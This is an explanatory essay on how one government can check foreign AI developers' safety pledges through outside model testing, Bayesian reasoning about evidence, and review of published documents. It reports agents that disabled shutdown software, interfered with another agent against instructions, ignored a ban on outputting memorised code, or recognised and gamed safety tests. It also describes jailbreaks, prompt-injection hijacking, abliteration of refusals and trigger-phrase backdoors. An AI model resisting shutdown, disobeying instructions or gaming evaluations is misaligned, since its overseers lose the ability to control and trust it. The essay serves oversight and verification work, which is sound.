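# Verifying a foreign AI developer's safety commitments when one government acts alone

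## What developers promise and what checking a promise requires

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, limit or report on its systems. Some developers make these promises voluntarily, and others make them because the law requires it. Most of the promises concern frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and most of the companies that build these models have their headquarters in the United States or China. People in many other countries use these models, so governments there have a stake in whether the companies keep their promises. Frontier AI has no international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, so a government that wants to know whether a foreign developer has kept a promise must find out for itself.

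Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether another party has kept a commitment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes it more strongly, as confirming compliance with voluntary as well as obligatory commitments. A government acting alone usually can't confirm compliance, but it can get evidence that makes a breach seem more or less likely. How much that evidence can show depends first on what the developer promised.

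### The main texts

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from the United States and one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, centers on promises about thresholds. Each company promises to define the level at which a severe risk from its model would be intolerable and to assess whether a model has reached it. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two more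 Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined that month.

Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed their own safety commitments on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) attributes the commitments to the AI Industry Alliance, a trade association with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank. The signatories promise to set up safety teams, to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find failures) before each release or update, to protect data and infrastructure, to disclose what their models can and cannot do, and to fund safety research.

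Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the wording of the Chinese commitments close enough to Seoul's to suggest direct inspiration. He also points to a large difference. The Seoul text centres on red lines, while the Chinese text sets no threshold above which a company must hold a model back, though it has fuller provisions on data and infrastructure security and a line on open-source releases. Singer tentatively suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while Beijing was counting on AI for growth. Without such a threshold in DeepSeek's commitments, a foreign government cannot catch the company breaching one. A revised version of July 2025, which Secrss (2025) carries in Chinese and English, adds promises to assess the misuse of frontier systems and to cooperate internationally, but it still has no threshold for holding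 a model back.

Any detail is in the companies' own frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will evaluate a model for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and internal accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the model-testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had such a policy in December 2025, none of them Chinese. All twelve are among the twenty companies that signed at Seoul or joined later. The other eight are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Any of these eight may have published something that METR did not class as a policy, so a company's absence from the list is a reason to ask about its policy but does not establish a breach. A civil servant can do this check from a desk in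 an afternoon because the companies promised a specific document by a specific date.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text that creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord describes four layers of oversight, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it from outside, and a board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no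 common auditor and that the text prescribes no single test method. The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by the end of January. All six companies are foreign developers to the British or Japanese government, and the accord is the newest promise either government might want to check.

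### Product and process

A product commitment is a promise about how a released model behaves, such as refusing to help someone make a nerve agent. Anyone who has the model can test this by asking it for that help. A process commitment is a promise about what the developer does inside the company, such as testing a model before release or guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

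Nearly all the commitments in the four sets of texts concern developers' processes rather than their products. The accord comes closest to a product commitment in the clause under which companies ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but even there the companies promise a set of internal controls.

Testing a released model reveals less about the developer's process than it appears to. Mint reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside the alliance's first seventeen signatories, opened a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. A government can learn a good deal about Kimi from that result, but much less about what Moonshot did before release. The company may have skipped the tests, run poor ones, or seen the results and released the model anyway. Only skipping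 the tests would break a promise that merely committed the company to testing.

The table takes five typical promises and sets out what would settle each.

| Promise | Evidence that the developer kept it | Evidence that the developer broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Dated test logs for the exact version released; matching accounts from the staff who ran them | Internal records or testimony showing that no tests took place, or that they came after release |
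| Hold back above a danger threshold | A written threshold, results for every model including unreleased ones, and release decisions that match | A released model that scores above the company's own threshold in outside tests, without the safeguards its policy requires |
| Secure the weights | Access logs, an independent security audit, results of trial break-ins | Stolen weights in circulation, together with signs that the promised protections were missing |
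| Report incidents | A complete internal incident log that matches the reports sent | An incident that surfaced elsewhere, with proof that the company knew of it and stayed silent |
| Publish results | The publication, plus raw data showing that nothing important is missing | No publication by the promised date, or results that others cannot reproduce |

Almost everything in the middle column is held inside the company. More of the evidence in the right-hand column might reach an outsider, since a model or a leak can become public and outsiders can notice that a document is missing. An outside government therefore has a better chance of catching some breaches than of showing that a developer behaved well, and a developer with a clean record has little way of proving it without opening its files.

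The promises in some rows are harder to check than they appear. A theft of weights does not by itself prove a broken promise, because a skilled enough thief can succeed even when the company has done everything it undertook to do. The Seoul pledge covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it stops applying to a model once the developer publishes that model's weights for download. The promise to hold back takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold. Until then, a company that means to keep the promise will behave the same as one that does not.

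The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists compliance with process commitments, such as declared testing and mitigation protocols, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon, whereas many properties of the models themselves are hard to verify even for their developers. But the first method it lists is the human-led audit, which it says requires some access and trust, and it adds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. Verifying these commitments therefore depends on someone giving auditors access.

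### Vague promises and moving ones

Before looking for evidence, a checker can ask what observation would count as a breach. For many clauses, there is no clear answer. The Chinese signatories undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but each firm decides what is realistic, so almost any baseline would satisfy the clause. In the Seoul text, the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in eight numbered paragraphs. The duty to be transparent about implementation also has an exception for sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm, and the company itself judges the harm.

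The definitions in the Seoul commitments state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is possible when a company has published a precise threshold. A signatory that has published none has promised not to deploy a model above a threshold that nobody outside the company knows. If METR's count is right, eight signatories were in this position at the end of 2025, including all three Chinese ones.

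Developers also change their promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An official who began checking in January whether Anthropic was keeping its pledge would have found in March that the company had dropped it.

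Going by the text, Anthropic probably did not break its Seoul promise by doing this. Signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons. That reservation covers paragraphs I to VIII, including the pledge in paragraph IV to hold back a dangerous model. Even if only the approach may evolve and the outcome must stand, the outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which a company could claim to be doing under nearly any policy. A government that checks a commitment therefore has to establish which version was in force on the day of the conduct it is judging. It also has to watch for edits, since a pledge to pause requires nothing of the developer until the day it applies, when the pressure to rewrite it is greatest.

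### How much a piece of evidence is worth

If a promise is clear and fixed, a check is any procedure that either raises a flag or does not, such as a test of the model, a search of the company's publications or an appeal for tips from staff. Its detection rate is the chance that it raises a flag if the developer has broken the promise, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises a flag if the developer has kept the promise. Judging a check requires both rates, because a procedure that flags every developer has a perfect detection rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

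Bayes' rule combines the two numbers with what the government believed beforehand. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false: a probability of 20 per cent is 20 against 80, or odds of 1 to 4. When a check raises a flag,

odds of a breach afterwards = odds of a breach before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

To see why, suppose that 20 of 100 developers skipped their promised tests and 80 ran them. An outside laboratory tries to get dangerous answers out of each developer's model and flags the developer if it succeeds. It succeeds with 80 per cent of the models whose developers skipped the tests, but also with 40 per cent of the others, because a model can give dangerous answers even after honest testing. The laboratory therefore flags 16 developers that skipped the tests and 32 that ran them. The odds that a flagged developer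 skipped the tests are 16 to 32, or 1 to 2. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 80 ÷ 40, as the rule requires, gives the same result. A flag therefore raises the government's estimate of the chance that a developer skipped the tests from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent.

Suppose the check is instead a search for leaked internal records. Leaks are rare, so the search catches only 30 per cent of developers that break their commitments, but it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of those that keep them. The ratio of these rates is 30, so a flag raises the odds of a breach from 1:4 to 7.5:1, a probability of about 88 per cent. This makes the search much better than the other check for supporting an accusation, even though it misses most breaches.

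Looking for leaks is less useful than laboratory testing for clearing a developer. When a check finds nothing, we multiply the odds of guilt by the chance of no flag from a guilty developer divided by the chance of no flag from an innocent one. Finding no leak lowers the probability of guilt only from 20 per cent to 15, while a model that passes laboratory testing lowers it to about 8.

The probability that a flagged developer has broken the promise also depends on how common breaches are. If only one developer in a hundred breaks the promise, a flag from the leak search, which has a likelihood ratio of 30, raises the probability of a breach to about 23 per cent, so most flagged developers have kept the promise.

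A government can multiply in a second and third check as long as their errors do not share a cause. Two laboratories running the same set of questions on the same model are closer to one check than to two. The IAEA gets much of its strength from using independent sources. As Krawec describes it, the agency compares what a state declares with what its own inspectors collect and with outside information, so it can use each to find errors in the others. A government checking a foreign AI developer usually has the declarations and outside information but no inspectors.

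All the rates above are made up. Real ones are hard to get because there is no large record of confirmed breaches, so a government has to estimate them by reasoning rather than by counting cases. It cannot do even that for a promise like "realistic safety risk baselines", because nobody can tell whether a developer has kept it.

### Why a foreign developer is harder to check

A state can pass a law binding a company on its own soil, send officials with a warrant to read the test logs, and question the engineers under oath. Those officials have no authority across a border. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the 1927 *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A state can set conditions for access to its own market, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Such conditions give a foreign company a reason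 to cooperate, but they give the state's police no powers abroad.

Most of the evidence in the middle column of the table is abroad. The logs are on servers beyond the reach of domestic court orders, and the people who ran the tests are subject to another state's law. The UN board lists whistleblower protection as one of its four routes to verification, but a government can do little to protect an employee abroad from her employer, and even less to protect her from her own authorities.

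The board expects some of those authorities to see verification as an intrusion into domestic matters, or as a security risk, since basic facts about the location and size of computing facilities can reveal strategic information. In China, questioning a signatory may in effect mean questioning the government, because company and state are hard to separate. Singer points out that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western industry has, and that the 2024 commitments carry weight because of the ministry above CAICT.

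Even under the voluntary texts, the best information goes to a developer's home government. The Seoul signatories promise to share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The text does not mention foreign governments separately. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the Chinese signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. Newsday (2026) describes a US order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

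Even a government on friendly terms with developers may not get the access they promise. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

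The disadvantage varies by promise. It nearly disappears for a product commitment on a model with published weights, because a laboratory in Paris can download the model as easily as one in Beijing. It is largest for process commitments, where the obvious shortcut is to ask the developer's home government what it knows. A Chinese regulator may know a fair amount because, as Mint observes, the state imposes many of the safeguards there. Washington may know less about compliance with its own accord, because the auditors report to the companies' boards. Both governments also want their own industries to succeed, which could bias what they share.

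## Testing the foreign model from outside

A government can learn most about a foreign developer's model when the developer publishes the weights, because the government can then download the model and test it for as long as it likes without asking permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates American and foreign models, published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. CAISI mostly measured capability, or how well a model does tasks such as breaking into a computer or solving a maths problem. These results are relevant to promises to hold back a model whose capabilities exceed a danger threshold. CAISI also measured how readily some of the models refused dangerous requests, which is directly relevant to product commitments.

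### Getting a copy and running it properly

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Z.ai is the name that Zhipu AI, the Chinese signatory at Seoul, uses abroad. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API, which sends customers' requests to a copy on the company's machines. Z.ai therefore could not see the questions or change the model during the test.

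A model that is set up badly will score too low, so CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including how long the model should reason before it answers. It ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The match made a serious set-up error unlikely and confirmed that Z.ai had reported both scores accurately.

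This check can miss smaller errors. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics when CAISI did not use a prompt from Z.ai, which only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in this assessment and 24 per cent in a joint test by CAISI and British evaluators later the same month. A difference of a few points between two government reports may come from how the tests were run rather than from the models.

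A model's weights are not always available when a government wants to test it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published a joint evaluation on 23 July, so they presumably used a copy on someone else's servers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

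### Public and private questions

Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. A high score on a public benchmark may therefore reflect memorised answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, ran into this problem with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model learned the code during training.

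In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted those runs as successes and missed that the model broke the instruction, which may matter more to a government than the score.

CAISI keeps some of its questions secret for this reason. It built PortBench, an unpublished benchmark on which a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by more on PortBench (44 per cent against 60) than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark (74 per cent against 79). DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's full set of benchmarks,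 it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says that it committed to the set in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results.

DeepSeek was among the Chinese firms that promised in December 2024 to disclose what their models can and cannot do. CAISI's result is weak evidence that DeepSeek broke that promise. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, and a company can report true scores while choosing benchmarks on which its model does well. V4 Pro may have seen some public questions in training, or it may be worse at the kind of work PortBench tests. Because PortBench is secret, DeepSeek cannot rerun it to contest the score, and neither can a third government that is deciding whether to believe CAISI.

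### What the evaluations found

The first of the six evaluations came out in September 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, summarises it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. One test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

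CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The attacker does this by putting malicious instructions into data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

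In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also measured censorship in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. No safety commitment covers these answers, but a model's refusals of dangerous requests could also vary by language, and a laboratory that tested only in English would miss the difference.

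In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of a set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An official who saw only one of these tests would have thought the safeguards were either fairly good or absent, depending on the test. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

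UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. To reach the top level, a model must run code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 did this for none of the flaws, while the strongest models did it for an average of 20.

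The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

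CAISI published the latest of the six, which covers GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The Straits Times reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

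### Turning scores into one number

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing known as item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and CAISI assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

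If a model's ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If p is the chance of success, the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in their abilities. This ratio is the same for every task, so one number can describe the gap between the two models.

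CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. It weights five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. It then expresses ability on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A gain of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 199-point gap means that Opus 4.6 has 10^(199 ÷ 400), or about 3.1, times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that V4 Pro solves 50 per cent of the time, the odds for Opus 4.6 are therefore 3.1 to 1, a probability of 76 per cent. Opus 4.6 should solve a task about 26 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10 per cent of the time, and about 97 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it 90 per cent of the time. A short test might not show any difference in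 the last case.

The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 27 points for Opus 4.6 and 28 for V4 Pro. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 199 points give or take 39, and the true ratio of the odds probably lies between 2.5 and 3.9.

The assumption that one number is enough doesn't fit these two models very well. If it held exactly, the more able model would have the better chance on every task, but V4 Pro scored one to five points higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. Some of that may be noise. Opus 4.6 was well ahead on PortBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, where it scored 46 per cent against 32. A government worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking scores, since mathematics counts equally in an overall figure. CAISI's later reports include a separate figure for cyber.

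CAISI also converts the points into a time lag by estimating when American models reached the same level, which puts V4 Pro eight months behind. Such estimates vary with the choice of tests. For GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, CAISI estimated a lag of around four months, while Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven. UK AISI put the strongest open-weight models of early summer 2026 four to seven months behind.

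How many months a model trails its rivals hardly matters for checking a commitment, because no company has promised to stay a certain distance behind. A promise to hold a model back depends on an absolute level of capability, such as being able to attack a corporate network without human help. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is more relevant to that than its place on a trend line. Zhipu was one of the Seoul signatories without a policy in METR's survey, so CAISI would have no threshold to compare GLM-5.3's hacking ability with, even if it measured that ability precisely.

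### A test from inside China

Private companies also test models from outside. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 (Reuters, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, The Straits Times). Fangcun said it had no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. It used the public API, so a laboratory in London could have run the same tests.

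Fangcun tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, escape human oversight or manipulate people. In one test, the agent received a warning that software was about to shut it down, and it disabled that software in 39 per cent of trials. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. In a longer task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions said not to interfere.

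The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests much of the behaviour comes from the model prioritising its task when nobody has told it otherwise. A customer can largely fix that by adding one sentence to the instructions, though 2 per cent is still a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times a day. The new model also did better than earlier V4 models in several of the tests. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the evaluation did not mean his company had found problems specific to DeepSeek.

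None of this establishes that DeepSeek broke a promise, because the alliance's text sets no limit on how often an agent may resist shutdown.

### What a failure proves and what a clean run leaves open

One observed failure proves that a model can fail in that way. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because it cannot prove that the model never fails, but it does put an upper limit on how often the model fails under the test conditions.

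The limit is easy to work out. If a model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To get a limit at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

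Suppose a laboratory makes 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The upper limit on the model's failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is then about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. A model that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time would refuse all 300 requests with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but the laboratory cannot rule out a rate just under 1 per cent. If people sent the model a million dangerous requests, it might answer nearly 10,000. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the laboratory would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

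By the same arithmetic, 300 trials have only a 26 per cent chance of catching a model that fails once in a thousand requests. Capability tests have this problem too. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, about a third of ten-attempt tests would have recorded no successes, and the institutes might have reported that it could not complete the attack. Its score of 0 out of 41 on the top level of ExploitBench puts an upper limit of about 7 per cent on its success rate, and that limit applies only to flaws similar to the ones in the benchmark.

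The limit also holds only if the trials are independent. Testing 300 rewordings of one request doesn't meet that condition, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

The trials also have to resemble what the model will face in use. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but a government can learn little from that result about how the model would handle new attacks. CAISI then used an automated system that invents new attacks for each model and improves them round by round. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

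A deliberately hidden behaviour would be even harder to find. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a particular phrase, which 300 ordinary requests would almost certainly not include. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warns that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a real possibility, but a government could use it to dismiss any clean result, for a model from any country.

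### When the model recognises the test

The calculation above assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and that its results might therefore not fully reflect normal use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models recently went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

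Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request when it recognises a test, and it recognises 200 of 300 trials. Only the other 100 trials are evidence of how it behaves in use. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit on its failure rate in use is 3 ÷ 100, or 3 per cent, rather than 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. If the model recognises every trial, the trials set no limit on that rate.

Where the model's reasoning is visible, a tester can read it and set aside the runs in which the model mentions being tested. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. More realistic tests also help, but they cost more to build.

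Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks a shutdown warning is fictional may disable the software because it believes nothing real is at stake. The failure still proves that the model can disable the software, but the 39 per cent that Fangcun measured could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use, and the test alone cannot show which. A government can be more confident in a failure that produces harmful content, such as a working exploit, because the content is harmful whether or not the model thought the request was a test.

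### Safeguards on the developer's servers

Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others run separately on the developer's servers, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A government that downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies to a downloaded copy run without extra protection. It may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which could have filters in front of the model. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of American closed models with their filters on and those of Chinese models with no filters added. CAISI says this matches how people would use each of them, but warns that tests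 through the Chinese developers' APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards.

That is a fair comparison for a company choosing which model to install. It is a poor one for judging whether DeepSeek keeps a promise about its own service. For that, a government has to test the service, and each route has its own gaps:

| | Downloaded weights | Developer's API |
|---|---|---|
| Which version the government tests | A fixed file that others can test again | Whatever the developer is running that day |
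| Filters on the developer's servers | Missing | Included, but hard to tell apart from the model's own refusals |
| Whether the developer can see the test | No | Yes, and it could treat a known tester's account differently |
| Whether the tester can try removing the model's refusals | Yes | No |

The last row matters because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain or edit it until it stops refusing. One such method, abliteration, removes the refusal behaviour directly from the weights. CAISI did not try this on GLM-5.2 and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Even if a developer truthfully promises that its open-weight model refuses to help with an attack, the promise holds only for unmodified copies.

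A foreign government acting alone can test a closed American model only through its API. CAISI measured American models' hacking ability using versions with the filters switched off, which are not available to the general public. An outside tester without such a version may conclude that a model is weak when its filters are blocking it.

### Unreleased models and the developer's own conduct

Outside testing cannot begin until the developer releases something. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold also covers models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot download. For open weights, the government's results also come too late to prevent the release. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, 31 days after that model's release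 (CAISI, 2026). By then anyone could have downloaded the weights. The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week, and its results came out before the planned release of the weights, so Moonshot and other governments at least had a warning.

GLM-5.3 shows that even thorough testing of a model reveals little about whether its developer kept a process commitment. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Few released models have had as much outside attention since. CAISI tested it, and Irregular ran 13 attack scenarios, none of which the model refused. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round its safeguards in between 64 and 100 per cent of attempts,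 and none of those techniques worked on Anthropic's protected models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These results all indicate that the released model is dangerous and poorly protected. They make it somewhat more likely that Z.ai did little during the two-week delay, but they would look much the same if its engineers had worked hard and failed, or if the safeguards had been even weaker on 14 August. Comparing the model before and after the delay would help distinguish these cases, but Z.ai published only the later weights.

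## Reading what the developer publishes and reports

Z.ai could have published an account of what it did during its two-week delay, which testing GLM-5.3 could not show. Developers often release a model with a model card or system card that describes it and gives some test results. Some also publish technical reports and safety frameworks, and a developer may send a notice to those affected by an accident. For many process commitments, these documents are the only evidence a foreign government can get without asking for more.

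### Matching promises to documents

Checking what a developer publishes and reports is mostly clerical work. An official lists the developer's promises and the date each took effect, then looks for the document that would show the developer keeping each one. For a promise to test before release, that document is a test result for the exact model, dated no later than launch day. For a promise to report incidents, it is a notice giving the date of the incident and the date the company found out. The official also records what each document contains, because a developer can publish a model card with no safety results in it.

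Whether a gap in this list is evidence of a broken promise depends on what the developer promised. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had promised at Seoul to publish one by February 2025, and METR's survey found none either, so the gap is fairly good evidence that Z.ai broke its promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese commitments, which don't include that promise, so the gap is not evidence that either company broke its commitments.

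Developers sometimes revise their documents without announcing it. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has since published three more. The latest, version 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026 and was the only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. An official who relied on press releases would have missed it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of the previous version, now includes the date of the update.

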